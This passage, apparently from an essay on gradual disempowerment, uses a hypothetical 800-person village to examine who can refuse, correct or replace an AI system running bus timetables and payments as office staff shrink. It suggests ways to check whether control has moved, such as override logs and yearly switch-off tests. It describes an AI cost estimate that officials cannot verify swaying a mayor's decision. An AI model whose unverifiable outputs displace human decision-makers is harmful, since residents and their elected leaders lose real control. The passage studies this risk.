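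But the new timetable comes with a warning that keeping the stop will cost 9 million yen and delay the school run by 20 minutes. Neither the mayor nor her staff can tell whether this is true. If she believes it, she may give up the stop after all. She can still refuse any result, but only the supplier or the prefecture can check the estimate. To replace the system, she would need another supplier, or a neighbouring town or the prefecture to take over the work.

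| Staff | Who can refuse a result | Who can correct it | Who can replace the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | The official, the section chief, the mayor | The official who knows the field | The office, by hand at first |
| 10 | The official, the mayor | The official in some fields; the prefecture or supplier in the rest | The office for a few months, then a new supplier chosen with outside help |
| 3 | The mayor, or an official who suspects a mistake | Mostly the prefecture or supplier | The prefecture, a neighbouring town or another supplier |

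At every stage the assembly can also refuse to fund the system, though with three officials it would need to arrange a substitute first.

Cutting the office from 30 officials to three also means that fewer residents live with someone who helps run the village. If all 30 officials live there, each with one or two other people, their households include 60 to 90 residents, or about a tenth of the population. Officials would have heard about the bus at home. With three officials, the share falls to about 1%. A real village would also be unlikely to stay at 800 people, because some of the 27 families without a job at the office would move away. Automating the office in response to population decline would then add to the decline.

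### What would show that authority had moved?

Formal authority is easy to trace, because a statute would have to name the AI system as the decision-maker. It is harder to tell whether a system has practical control, since a mayor who accepts every recommendation may do so because the recommendations are good.

The village's dependence on AI is also poor evidence that the AI holds authority. The village office can't run without electricity, but the power company doesn't choose the bus routes. Unlike electricity, though, AI proposes a route and estimates what the alternatives would cost. So the village needs to know what happens when its elected leaders want a different route.

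The clearest sign that a village's leaders had lost practical control would be repeated failure to carry out their public decisions on matters within the village's legal powers. For example, the mayor might announce that a hamlet will keep its bus, and the assembly might fund it, but a year later there is still no bus because nobody can get the AI system to schedule it and nobody can run the service without the system.

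Control that a locality loses might not pass to AI. If the supplier could have changed a bus timetable but refused, the supplier had control, and the same is true of a prefecture or ministry. AI would have control only if none of them could change the result in time to matter. This is unlikely for a bus timetable if the operator can switch the software off. It is a little easier to imagine for winter payments, if everyone agrees that the system is wrong but nobody can work out the right amounts before the snow comes.

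Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in forming policy and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. A village could do this cheaply by recording each time the mayor or assembly overrules the AI, and how long residents wait for the changed result. It could switch the system off for a week each year and count how many urgent payments still arrive on time. It could also track whom residents approach. If farmers stop visiting the mayor and start asking one another how to word an application so that the software accepts it, that would suggest they think the software makes the decisions.
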